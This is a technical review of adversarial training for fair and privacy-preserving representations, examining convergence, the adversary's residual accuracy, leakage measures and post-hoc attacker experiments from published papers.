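Zhang and colleagues set γ = √t at training step t to counter the drift towards demographic parity in their first runs, and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t to avoid divergence. The adversary's term therefore shrinks like 1/√t and the task's term like 1/t. Over 10,000 steps, these factors add up to about 200 for the adversary and 10 for the task, although the Adam optimiser changes the actual proportions by rescaling gradients. Because γ keeps growing, such a run moves towards a game in which only hiding S matters and does not solve the game for any fixed γ.

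Zhang and colleagues also feared that the adversary would get stuck ignoring the prediction if it set a particular scaling factor to zero, so they designed it to rule this out. They call the method "hard to get right and often touchy" and warn that wrong settings make it diverge quickly. *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) also describes adversarial methods as unstable and sometimes counter-productive.

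### Does zero-sum training go round in circles?

In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) trace the instability to the zero-sum score. They keep the adversary's log loss but train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, which is highest when every class has equal probability. They compare an adversary that gives three classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 with one that gives each class a third. If the first class is the true one, both have the same log loss, but the uneven output is more informative. The encoder's penalty can also use records where S is unknown, though the adversary still needs some records with S.

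When the adversary plays its best response, however, both scores have the same average, H(S|R). The maximum-entropy game therefore has the same Stackelberg solutions as the zero-sum game, and any advantage it has must come from the path that training takes.

Roy and Boddeti study the path of training in a game with three weights. The encoder multiplies an input that is always 1 by w₁, and the adversary and predictor multiply the result by w₂ and w₃, respectively, to get their log-odds. The four combinations of Y and S are equally common, so there is nothing to learn. They plot the training directions near the origin with w₃ held at 0, and report from these plots that zero-sum training circles the origin without converging, while maximum-entropy training converges to it.

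The equations do not support this. In continuous zero-sum training, w₁² + γw₂² stays constant, so the weights move along an ellipse. But the adversary's best report is always 50%, so its gradient shrinks w₂ until it reaches 0 and the motion stops. With γ = 1, a run that starts at w₁ = 0.006 and w₂ = 0.008 ends at w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 0. In the maximum-entropy version, both weights shrink while w₁² − γw₂² stays almost constant, and a run from the same start ends at w₁ = 0 and w₂ ≈ 0.0053. Both versions converge, generally to a point other than the origin, and in both the adversary ends up reporting 50%.

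Roy and Boddeti's stability test, which uses eigenvalues at the equilibrium, also cannot distinguish the two versions, because all the second derivatives it relies on are zero at the origin.

#### A game that does cycle

Cycles appear once the input carries information about S. In the worked population, let R be w when Y = 1 and −w when Y = 0, and let the adversary's log-odds for S = 1 be u × R. If the task is left out, γ = 1 and training is continuous, then w² + u² stays constant, as before. The adversary's best response is to choose u so that uw = ln 4, or about 1.39, which means giving S = 1 a probability of 80% when Y = 1 and 20% when Y = 0.

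If training starts at w = 1 with an untrained adversary at u = 0, the product uw can never exceed 0.5, so the adversary never reaches its best response and the weights cycle forever. The adversary learns the code, the encoder reverses the code's sign, and the adversary has to relearn it. The adversary's accuracy alternates between 80% and 20%. But except when w passes through zero, R reveals the label, and a newly trained attacker would be right 80% of the time.

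If training starts at w = 2 instead, the weights come to rest at about w = 1.86 and u = 0.75. The adversary is then at its best response, and the encoder's gradient is also zero because slightly rescaling R has no first-order effect on the adversary's loss. Training has converged, but nothing is hidden, and w is at its worst possible value for the encoder against this adversary. Each finite training step increases w² + u² slightly, so the cycle from w = 1 also widens until it can stall in the same way.

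This example shows a gap in the convergence argument of *When Popularity Fails*. Its proof finds the best adversary, then the best encoder against it. Because both gradients vanish at that point, the paper concludes that training reaches a stable local Nash equilibrium. Vanishing gradients are necessary for such an equilibrium but not sufficient, and they don't show that training reaches it. The paper does add that its theory describes expected behaviour and does not strictly guarantee optimality.

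### Does the adversary end up undecided?

In the same proof, the adversary outputs 0.5 for everyone at equilibrium. Roy and Boddeti similarly claim that if S and Y are independent, the best encoder leaves the adversary with equal probabilities for all values of S. Neither claim holds in general, because the best adversary outputs P(S|R), which must average to P(S) over all people. If two-thirds of the people are men, the outputs cannot all be 0.5.

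Roy and Boddeti's proof is wrong because it requires only that the adversary's probabilities add up to one, not that they come from a real population. *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct result for the label-blind game without a task, which is that R is independent of S and the adversary outputs each group's share of the population. In the label-aware game, the adversary outputs each group's share among people with the same label.

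The maximum-entropy method is still valid after the correction, because against an adversary that responds fully, the entropy is highest when R and S are independent, whatever the group sizes. The mistake matters for anyone monitoring a training run, because on the Adult data, an output of 50% for everyone would be a sign that the adversary has not even learned that most of the people are men.

### The leakage Roy and Boddeti measured

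To measure leakage, Roy and Boddeti froze the encoder and trained a new network to predict S. They compared their results with those of Xie's zero-sum method. All figures are accuracies, in percent.

| Data and hidden attribute | Task, zero-sum | Task, maximum entropy | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces, lighting | 89 | 89 | 57 | 40 |
| German credit, gender | 74.4 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 72.7 |
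| Adult income, gender | 84.4 | 84.6 | 67.7 | 65.5 |

The result on faces is the most convincing, with much less leakage and no loss on the task, though 40% is still twice the rate of random guessing.

The attacker's 65.5% accuracy on Adult is too low to be a measure of leakage, because always guessing "man" is right for 66.7% of the test records that Zhang and colleagues used.

The gain of 12 points on the German credit task is also doubtful. In *Differentiable Optimal Adversaries for Learning Fair Representations*, Ferber, Gupta and colleagues took their encoder and predictor designs from Roy and Boddeti, but reached at most 70.7% with the maximum-entropy method. An ordinary network with no adversary reached 73.0%.

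Roy and Boddeti report their largest improvement on CIFAR-100, where the task is to name an image's broad category and S is one of five narrow classes within it. At one setting, the predictor was right 59.1% of the time and the attacker only 2.8%. A much simpler attack, which takes the predictor's output and guesses at random among the five classes in that category, would be right for a fifth of the images that the predictor gets right, or 11.8% of all images. The representation therefore allowed an attack at least four times as accurate as the trained attacker.

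A similar calculation applies to their CIFAR-10 experiment, where the task is to separate six living classes from four non-living ones. At 92.3% task accuracy, guessing a class at random within the predicted group is right at least 18% of the time, while the trained attacker was right 12% of the time. No representation can reach the ideal Roy and Boddeti describe, perfect task accuracy with the attacker at chance (10% here), because knowing the correct group is enough to guess the class 20% of the time.

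### What training can be proved to reach

Proofs about training need some extra assumption, which debiasing may not satisfy. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) reviews work on hidden convexity, in which the payoff is convex and concave in some underlying quantities even though it is neither in the networks' weights. Plain gradient training can cycle or diverge even in such games, but it converges under stronger versions of the condition. If the encoder and predictor act as a team, the label-blind game on the worked population lacks hidden convexity, because a convex–concave game ordinarily has the same value whichever side moves first, and this one does not.

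#### Step size

Acuna and colleagues assume that training starts close to a strict local Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by a small move alone. They then ask why gradient descent fails even there. Near the equilibrium, the players' mutual reactions make the weights rotate as they approach it, and finite steps overshoot the curve. If the eigenvalues of the linearised training dynamics are −p ± qi, with the rotation q larger than the pull p, the step size must stay below

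2p / (q² − p²).

In the paper's numerical example, the adversary and encoder react strongly to each other (p = 3 and q ≈ 99), so the limit is about 0.0006. The paper reports 0.0062, ten times what its formula gives.

Their remedy is a Runge–Kutta method, a standard way of following a curve accurately. In its simplest form, each update takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and averages them with the gradients at the starting point. Each update took less than twice as long as an ordinary one. On a task that transfers from computer-generated to real images, the accuracy of the original domain-adversarial method rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a stronger version of the method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4% in about a third of the training steps.

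These figures measure task accuracy in domain adaptation, so they do not show that the source is any harder to identify from the features. The theory also guarantees only a local Nash equilibrium, and Acuna and colleagues say it is hard to verify that training starts near one. More accurate steps would not help in the two-weight example above, because even continuous-time training cycles forever there.

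#### A faster or fully trained adversary

Training can imitate the Stackelberg order by letting the adversary learn much faster than the encoder. Jin and colleagues define a local version of the Stackelberg solution, called a local minimax point, where the encoder cannot gain from a small change once the adversary responds with a small change of its own. They prove that as the adversary's learning rate grows without limit relative to the encoder's, the points where training can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points.

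The theorem does not cover points where the payoff has no curvature in some direction of the adversary's weights, and debiasing can produce such points. Once R is constant, an adversary can change its weight on R, offset the change with its intercept, and keep exactly the same loss. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a point with constant R is a local minimax point.

Jin and colleagues show a stronger result for training in which a solver brings the adversary to within ε of its best response before each encoder step. This procedure does not cycle. Over T steps, the average of a squared measure of the slope of the encoder's Stackelberg objective is at most the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√T and a term proportional to ε. The encoder ends up where the objective is nearly flat, which may be a poor local optimum. Sadeghi's closed-form adversaries serve the same purpose by computing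 the best response exactly.

Ferber and colleagues fit a logistic regression adversary to completion at each step and also calculate how its weights would change if the encoder changed. This calculation should add little for the zero-sum score, because at the adversary's optimum a small change in its weights has no first-order effect on its loss, apart from a penalty on large weights. Most of the benefit must then come from completing the fit. The maximum-entropy version scores the encoder differently, so the change in the adversary's weights matters there.

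On the Adult data, with attackers limited to less than 68% accuracy, the fully fitted zero-sum method predicted income correctly for 82.5% of people, and alternating training did so for 81.6%. With the maximum-entropy score, both ways of training reached 81.9%. These are the best test results over many weights, so they overstate every method's accuracy. On COMPAS, the limits on the attacker's accuracy started at 98%, so even the better encoders may have let an attacker predict race almost perfectly.

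#### A convergence proof from 2024

Qi and colleagues prove that training converges even if the adversary isn't fully trained at each step. Their encoder learns from unlabelled images, using a loss that pulls the representations of altered copies of the same image together and pushes those of different images apart. The adversary receives R for the small share of images whose S is known. The method takes one adversary step per encoder step. It reaches a point where the gradient of the encoder's Stackelberg objective is at most ε in size after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, the same rate as ordinary gradient training of a single network.

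The proof requires the adversary's gradient to point towards its nearest optimum with at least a minimum strength, λ, for every encoder. Qi and colleagues cite a proof of this condition for very wide networks. For a linear adversary, the condition becomes harder to satisfy as debiasing succeeds. The curvature of the loss in any direction depends on how much R varies in that direction, so λ must shrink as the encoder removes variation from R. One term in the required number of steps grows like 1/λ³.

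They tested the method on celebrity photographs, with sex as S and "attractive" as the label to predict, and gave the adversary the sex for 5% of the training images. Adding the adversary to the unlabelled training reduced the equalized odds gap from 25.4 points to 14.9 and accuracy from 80.5% to 80.0%. Supervised versions of the zero-sum and maximum-entropy methods, trained only on that 5% of the images, had gaps of 32.1 and 30.7 points, both larger than the 25.6-point gap of a supervised model without debiasing.

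At the equilibrium that Qi and colleagues describe for the game without a task, R is independent of S, and the model would label the two sexes "attractive" equally often. In the trained model, the rates for the two sexes still differed by 36.5 points, down from 44.5 without the adversary. This is consistent with their convergence theorem, because R and S can still be dependent at a point where the weighted objective is flat.

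## How accurate the adversary remains at the ideal equilibrium

Suppose training works perfectly, so that the adversary plays its best response and R is exactly independent of S, marginally in the label-blind game and given Y in the label-aware game. The adversary still guesses many people's groups correctly, because some groups are more common than others.

### Two formulas

The most accurate adversary picks the most probable value of S given what it sees. In the label-blind game, independence makes the posterior equal to the overall group shares for every value of R, so

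residual accuracy = max P(s), the share of the largest group.

In the label-aware game, the posterior is P(S|Y). The adversary picks the largest group for each label, and

residual accuracy = Σ P(y) × max P(s|y).

In the example population, the first formula gives 50% and the second gives 80%, so a label-aware adversary can be right 80% of the time even when the encoder is perfect.

The second figure exceeds the first only if no single group is the largest for every label. On the Adult test records, men are the majority at both income levels, so both figures are 66.7%, even though income carries 0.036 bits of information about sex.

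The adversary with the lowest log loss is not always the most accurate one. Zhang and colleagues describe an adversary that draws its guess at random from the posterior, and say it reaches the optimal accuracy. But if the posterior is 80% and 20%, this adversary is right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while one that always picks the likelier group is right 80% of the time.

### A proof that puts the adversary at 0.5

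The convergence proof in *When Popularity Fails* arrives at its output of 0.5 in three steps. Write a and a′ for the two values of the attribute:

1. For a fixed encoder, the best adversary outputs D(a) = P(a|R,y) / (P(a|R,y) + P(a′|R,y)).
2. The encoder then minimises a Jensen–Shannon divergence between P(S|R,y) and P(S|y), which is zero exactly when P(a|R,y) = P(a|y).
3. That equality makes the two terms in the denominator equal, so the adversary outputs 0.5 for everyone.

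The third step of the proof doesn't follow. The two terms in the denominator add up to 1, so at independence the output is P(a|y). This equals 0.5 only if the two groups are equally common among examples with label y, and the proof requires that for every label. Equal group sizes overall are not enough. In the worked population the two groups are the same size, but the ideal label-aware adversary still outputs 0.8 and 0.2.

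The paper trains its adversary with the ordinary log loss for predicting each user's own attribute. The second and third steps would be right for a different adversary, one that sees R, y and a value of the attribute and judges whether that value is the person's own or a random draw from people with the same label. That adversary's best output is P(a|R,y) / (P(a|R,y) + P(a|y)), which is 0.5 when R and the attribute are independent given y, regardless of the group proportions.

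The mistake affects how the paper interprets its experiment. On MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings, the adversary's loss on users settled near 0.693 nats (ln 2, or 1 bit). The paper calls this the loss of random guessing and takes it as confirmation that the user representations are invariant to the attribute. It does not name the attribute, but gender is the dataset's only two-valued user attribute.

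*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) reports that men are 71.7% of the dataset's 6,040 users. An adversary that ignored R and output that share for everyone would have a loss of 0.596 nats. The paper's loss averages over pairs of users and items, which gives active users more weight. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) reports that men account for 75.4% of the interactions, and outputting that share would give a loss of 0.558. Unless something in the training balanced the groups, an adversary with a loss of 0.693 did worse than one that ignored R and output the share of men. An adversary that outputs 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.693 even if R explicitly encodes each user's gender.

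Balancing the groups would make 0.5 the right target. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) weights the adversary's log loss to offset the shortage of women. With these weights, the ideal label-blind adversary outputs 0.5. For a label-aware adversary to do the same, the groups must be weighted separately within each label. The loss in *When Popularity Fails* uses neither kind of weight.

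### Baseline accuracy does not prove independence

Independence brings the adversary's accuracy down to the baseline, but accuracy can also sit at the baseline while R leaks. Take a new population in which 80% of people have S = 1, and let R split everyone into two equal halves. Out of 100 people:

| | R = 0 | R = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| S = 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The probability that S = 1 is 1.0 in the half with R = 1 and 0.6 in the other half. The best guess is S = 1 in both halves, which is right for 80 people, the same number as without R. But the uncertainty about S falls from 0.722 bits to half of h(0.6), or 0.485 bits, so R provides 0.236 bits of information about S. A lender who approved only people with R = 1 would approve 62.5% of the S = 1 group and nobody in the other group.

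Accuracy rises above the baseline only if some value of R makes the smaller group the more probable one. With two groups, R can therefore do a lot of sorting unnoticed. The worst case separates people into one set where the groups are equally common and another that contains only the larger group. If the larger group's share is π, a decision based on that R can have a demographic parity gap of

(2π − 1) / π

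with no change in accuracy. That is 75 points when π is 80%, and 50 points on the Adult test records. When the groups are equal in size it is zero, so an accuracy of 50% for the best adversary does then prove independence. The same holds for any number of equally large groups. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which tests whether representations exported from a language model reveal race, uses evaluation sets balanced across five classes, and its reference value of 20% is correct there.

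Resheff and colleagues' data were not balanced by gender. Men made up 71.7% of users, so always guessing "man" gives a baseline accuracy of 71.7%. Without an adversary, a classifier predicted gender from the ten-number user representations with 77.0% accuracy. After adversarial training, six of the eight classifiers they tried were within 0.1 points of the baseline, and the other two were below it. They conclude that the representations contain no gender information that a further classifier could recover. The drop from 77.0% shows that training removed some gender information, but with this share of men, an accuracy of 71.7% is compatible with a parity gap of up to 60 points. Resheff and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no provable guarantee.

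#### The Adult predictions, recomputed

The label-aware game has the same blind spot, and Zhang's experiment on the Adult data is an example. An adversary that sees the yes-or-no prediction and the true label can distinguish four kinds of people. The published counts give the share of men in each:

| True income | Prediction | Men, no adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 59% | 61% |
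| Low | High | 85% | 63% |
| High | Low | 82% | 84% |
| High | High | 86% | 85% |

Before debiasing, low earners whom the model marked as high earners were much more likely to be men than other low earners were. Afterwards, the share of men depended almost entirely on true income. But men were the majority in all eight cells, so the best guess was always "man", and the adversary was right 66.7% of the time both before and after. Its accuracy therefore didn't reflect the fall in conditional leakage from about 0.011 bits to about 0.0001.

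### A score that bounds every classifier

Madras and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each group equal weight however small it is. For an adversary that outputs a guess h of 0 or 1 from R, their score is

L(h) = P(h = 0 | S = 0) + P(h = 1 | S = 1) − 1.

The adversary's score is 0 if it ignores the representation R and 1 if it is always right. The best achievable score, L*, is provably at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any yes-or-no classifier built on R.

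The proof turns the classifier into an adversary. Let g be any classifier on R, and suppose it says 1 more often in the group with S = 0. Now use it to guess the group: guess S = 0 when g = 1, and S = 1 when g = 0. The score of this adversary is

P(g = 1 | S = 0) + P(g = 0 | S = 1) − 1 = P(g = 1 | S = 0) − P(g = 1 | S = 1),

which is g's parity gap. If g favours the other group, swap the guesses. The best adversary scores at least as well as this one, so L* is at least the gap.

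No smaller bound would work, because the best adversary is itself a classifier on R with a parity gap of L*. The adversary's best score, L*, is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of R. A firm that buys the representations to discriminate can reach a gap of L*, and a firm that cares only about accuracy cannot exceed it.

For equalized odds, the adversary also sees Y, and its score adds up the same expression for the two labels:

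L(h) = Σ over y of [P(h = 0 | S = 0, Y = y) + P(h = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) − 1].

The best value bounds the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. The proof builds an adversary from g as before, but separately for each label. The adversary needs the label because the same output of g may count as a sign of S = 1 among people with Y = 1 and of S = 0 among people with Y = 0. For example, against the 70% code for the worked population, a label-blind adversary scores 0, while a label-aware adversary scores 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, because the code's false negative rates and false positive rates each differ by 37.5 percentage points between the groups.

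On the Adult counts, an adversary that sees the yes-or-no prediction and the label can score 0.149 without debiasing and 0.016 with it. The score therefore reflects the improvement that accuracy did not. Here it equals the sum of the two gaps for that one predictor. Madras and colleagues note that training against an adversary that sees only the outputs amounts to adding the predictor's own unfairness to its loss. The bound then applies only to that predictor, whereas it applies to all classifiers if the adversary sees R and is the best possible one.

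### Is log loss the wrong score for unequal groups?

Madras and colleagues argue that it is, because log loss averages over everyone and so pulls the adversary towards getting the majority right. Their example has a minority of 5%:

| | R = 0 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| S = 1 | 3% | 2% |

The adversary with the lowest log loss gives S = 1 a probability of 3.2% when R = 0 and 40% when R = 1. Both are below half, so it predicts S = 0 for everyone and its group-normalised score is 0. An adversary trained on that score predicts S = R and scores 0.368.

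The example proves less than they claim. The score of 0 comes from turning the probabilities into guesses at a cut-off of one half. The log loss does respond to R, falling from 0.286 bits to 0.241, so training an encoder against it pushes the encoder to remove the difference. At exact independence, the two scores impose the same condition.

The objection still holds in part, because log loss gives the encoder less reason to hide a difference between groups when one group is small. R reveals 0.046 bits about group membership in this example. If the groups were equal in size and R kept its distribution within each group, it would reveal 0.166 bits, although the total variation distance would still be 0.368. For a fixed γ, the encoder therefore gains just over a quarter as much from hiding the same difference when the minority is 5%. Weighting the log loss by group size removes this effect.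 Madras and colleagues also compared the two scores on the Adult data. Theirs gave more accurate predictions at small parity gaps, but they concede that it can be hard to optimise by gradient methods.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, show that leakage in bits bounds the parity gap too. They point out that the usual argument, that no later processing of R can add information about S, does not imply this on its own. The extra steps are short:

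- The parity gap Δ of any classifier on R is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of R.
- I(R;S) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each group's distribution from the overall one, weighted by group size.
- The overall distribution is a mixture of the two, so each group's distance from it is the distance between the groups times the other group's share.
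- A divergence is at least 2/ln 2 times the square of the total variation distance, by Pinsker's inequality.

If π is one group's share, putting these together gives

I(R;S) ≥ 2.9 × π(1 − π) × Δ².

Gupta and colleagues use a sharper inequality in the last step. But they bound the gap by twice the total variation distance in the first step, so their limit on a small gap is about twice as large as it needs to be.

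For R = Y in the worked population, the formula limits the gap to 62 points, and the true gap is 60. The formula also quantifies Madras's objection. A leakage of 0.01 bits limits the gap to 12 points when the groups are equal in size, but only to 27 points when one group is 5% of the population. With more than two groups, the limit in Gupta's version depends on the smallest group's share of the population. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses the same inequality to cover every later model and task at once.

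### Choosing a measure

Balanced accuracy is the adversary's accuracy on each group, averaged over the groups. With two groups, the highest possible balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half the total variation distance, so each measure can be computed from the other. The table compares them with plain accuracy and leakage for the best label-blind adversary. Its second row shows a new code for the worked population, which gives S for a random 60% of people and is blank for the rest.

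| Representation | Larger group | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Total variation | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked population, R = Y | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.278 |
| Worked population, S stated for 60% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Posteriors of 0.6 and 1.0 | 80% | 80% | 81% | 0.63 | 0.236 |
| Madras's example | 95% | 95% | 68% | 0.37 | 0.046 |

The first two rows differ only in leakage. Both codes allow the same parity gap, but the second reveals the group of 60 people in 100 with certainty, while under the first an attacker can never be more than 80% confident about anyone's group. Total variation or balanced accuracy is therefore the better measure if the concern is unequal decisions, and leakage is better for privacy. Plain accuracy is unsuitable for either purpose unless the groups are equal in size.

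Ganhör and colleagues report both accuracy and balanced accuracy for recommenders trained on MovieLens-1M. From an ordinary model's user representations, an attacker identified gender with 69.2% accuracy, below the 71.7% from always guessing "man". Its balanced accuracy was 70.7%. The attacker was trained on equal numbers of men and women, so its training did not favour the majority. Adversarial training reduced balanced accuracy to 57.2%. The parity gap of the attacker's output is twice the amount by which balanced accuracy exceeds 50%, so it fell from 41 points to 14. Ganhör and colleagues rightly describe the debiased model as still containing considerable bias.

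The parity gap that a given accuracy allows depends on the number of groups. With k groups, if the adversary's best balanced accuracy is b, the parity gap between two of the groups can be as large as kb − 1. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* measures leakage as the distance between accuracy and 20%, which is chance for five groups. With five groups, a distance of 2 points still allows a parity gap of up to 10 points.

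An accuracy slightly above the baseline is even harder to interpret. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on health insurance records, where S was whether a person was over or under 70. A separate network predicted S from R with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group. Even if no attacker could do better than 76.1%, the largest parity gap that R allows could be anywhere from 8 to 68 points. It is 8 points if R identifies a few members of the smaller group and carries no information about anyone else, and 68 points if R also identifies about two-thirds of the larger group.

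Log loss can also mislead in practice, because a trained network's errors can push it far above the true conditional entropy. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on hiding attributes in face-recognition data, found that one of its attackers had a higher log loss on new people than it would have had by always predicting the group shares, because the network made confident mistakes. A loss below that benchmark is evidence of leakage, but a loss at or above it shows only that this attacker failed. *TEMPER* uses balanced accuracy as its main measure because it does not depend on how confident the predictions are.

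Guesses that are wrong more often than chance can also be informative. With two groups of equal size, reversing the answers of an attacker that is right 20% of the time makes it right 80% of the time. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026), an audit of methods for removing personal attributes from text, includes an example. On a set of medical questions, one method ranked first for keeping attack accuracy low, but sixth of eight when the audit measured how far the attacker's ranking of people was from random in either direction.

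Some leakage can be proved without an adversary. Resheff and colleagues show that a prediction that carries more than H(Y|S) bits about Y must reveal something about S, which also follows from Zamani and colleagues' bound for the label-blind game. This result is of little use on the Adult test records, where income carries only 0.036 bits about sex. The predictor's log loss would have to fall below 0.036 bits before the result proved any leakage, and ordinary classifiers have a much higher log loss.

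## Attackers trained after the encoder is fixed

The measures in the last section describe the best possible adversary, but a designer can only train a particular network. Let F be the set of functions that the network can represent, such as all logistic regressions on R. The adversary's log loss during training is then a sum of three quantities:

adversary's loss = H(S|R) + class gap + lag.

The class gap is the lowest loss that any function in F achieves minus H(S|R). The lag is the current adversary's loss minus that lowest loss. Even when R reveals S exactly, the adversary's loss can be as high as H(S), either because F contains no function that predicts S well from R or because training hasn't found one yet.

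If the designer knew that the lag was zero, a loss of H(S) would prove that no function in F predicts S better than the group shares do, but it would not rule out better predictions by attackers outside F. Madras and colleagues' bound on the parity gap has the same limit. Its proof turns a classifier on R into an adversary, so when the adversary comes from F, the bound covers only classifiers in F. A firm that fits a different kind of model to R may end up with a much larger gap.

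The adversary lags because each encoder update makes the features it currently relies on less useful, and it has to find others while the representation is still changing. An attacker trains on a fixed R and can train for as long as needed. The two-weight game that cycles forever is an extreme case of lag.

### Elazar and Goldberg's experiment

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave the attacker the same architecture as the adversary. Both therefore had the same class gap, so any advantage the attacker had on the same representation had to come from lag.

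The experiments used two collections of Twitter messages. In the first, S indicated whether a message was in African-American or Standard American English, as a stand-in for race. An earlier model had assigned these labels from the author's location and words, so the text predicted S unusually well. The second collection covered 436 users whose gender and age group annotators had inferred from online profiles. Each collection had at least 160,000 training messages and 10,000 test messages.

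Elazar and Goldberg deleted emojis and mentions of other users from the messages. One task was to predict whether the deleted emojis were positive or negative, and the other was to predict whether the message had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the task label carried no information about S and a random guess of S was right half the time. The encoder therefore gained little on the task by keeping S.

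The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a message word by word, and the predictor and adversary each had one hidden layer. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed near there. With sentiment as the task and race as S, it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network on the same messages. The new network predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. All figures in the table are accuracies, in percent.

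| Task and hidden attribute | Task, no adversary | Task, with adversary | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some information, eliminating more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row but only about a sixth of it for gender. The remaining advantage was not trivial. Because the groups were equal in size, an attacker with 63.1% accuracy is a classifier with a parity gap of 26 points.

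Elazar and Goldberg considered whether the encoder and adversary had overfitted, removing S only from the training messages. To check, they trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training messages and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3% across the four settings, so S was still readable in messages that the adversary had trained on. An attacker tested on messages not used in adversarial training did slightly better than before, at 59.7% instead of 56.0% for race in the sentiment task.

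They also looked for the source of the leak by combining parts of two encoders, one that leaked a lot and one that leaked little. The recurrent part contributed more to the leak than the table of word vectors did. The word vectors still mattered, perhaps partly because of rare words. Messages that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than messages on which the attackers split evenly. Rare words receive few updates in training, so the adversary has few chances to make the encoder neutralise them.

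#### Larger adversaries, heavier weights and ensembles

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether a stronger adversary would close the gap. They tried up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, weights γ from 0.5 to 5 instead of 1, and up to ten adversaries at once with different random starting weights. They kept the attacker the same. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, with sentiment as the task for race and mentions as the task for gender and age.

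| Adversary used in training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| Standard | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Best of the larger adversaries | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Best of the other weights | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

Using five adversaries helped in every column, but using two left more information about race than using one, and with ten the encoder could not learn the task. The encoder also failed to learn the sentiment task when the weight was 5. On that task, no other weight and no larger adversary beat the standard setting. Larger adversaries, with 5,000 and 8,000 units, left age slightly easier to predict than training with no adversary did. Combining the changes brought no further improvement.

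The ranking of these remedies is uncertain because sampling error alone is about one percentage point either way with 10,000 test messages, and two of the rows report the best of several settings. The more reliable finding is that no single setting worked well for all three attributes and none stopped the leakage.

The results were worse when S and the task were related. Elazar and Goldberg built a second version of the sentiment data with proportions like those of the worked population, 80% and 20%. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so that sentiment could not help it predict race. The standard adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 73.5% to 60.6%, and five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%. Every larger adversary left more leakage than the standard one.

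### The same gap in 2026

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the adversary from lagging by giving it more training. They predicted the age of mice from gene activity while trying to hide each sample's sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source study. In each round, they updated the adversary five times and the encoder twice against it. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, which they took as a sign that the encoder was suppressing the attributes.

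A plain logistic regression trained on the frozen representation still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Its balanced accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's weight rose, though not steadily.

Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that some attributes may be correlated with age. Too little capacity is an unlikely cause, because the adversary had several layers and a logistic regression is about the simplest attacker there is. Correlation with age could well make the encoder keep some leakage, as it does at γ = 3 in the worked population. But a well-trained adversary would have detected that leakage, so correlation cannot explain why a simpler model detected leakage that the adversary failed to detect.

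#### Judging by the strongest of four attackers

*TEMPER* hides gender or ethnicity in the lists of numbers that face-recognition systems store for each person. It trains four families of attacker on the finished representation: logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, a vote among the most similar stored faces, and a support vector classifier with a curved boundary between the groups. It reports the highest balanced accuracy among the four.

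The choice of attacker can change whether an encoder appears to have removed gender. For one encoder in the paper's ablation, the neural network predicted gender with 50.0% balanced accuracy and logistic regression with 50.8%, both about as good as guessing, but the vote among similar faces was right 64.3% of the time.

The paper also compares attackers with the adversary used in training. In one variant of the method, at all four weights, the adversary's balanced accuracy was at most 51.8%, while a neural network trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%. Lag could explain the gap, but so could the difference in inputs, because the adversary saw representations with random noise added and the attacker saw the stored versions without it.

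In a different ablation without this problem, the adversary saw the stored version, but the encoder started from random weights. Raising the adversary's weight from 3 to 30 then increased the attacker's balanced accuracy from 54.6% to 65.8%. The larger penalty made the representation worse at hiding gender, presumably because the encoder became better at evading that particular adversary.

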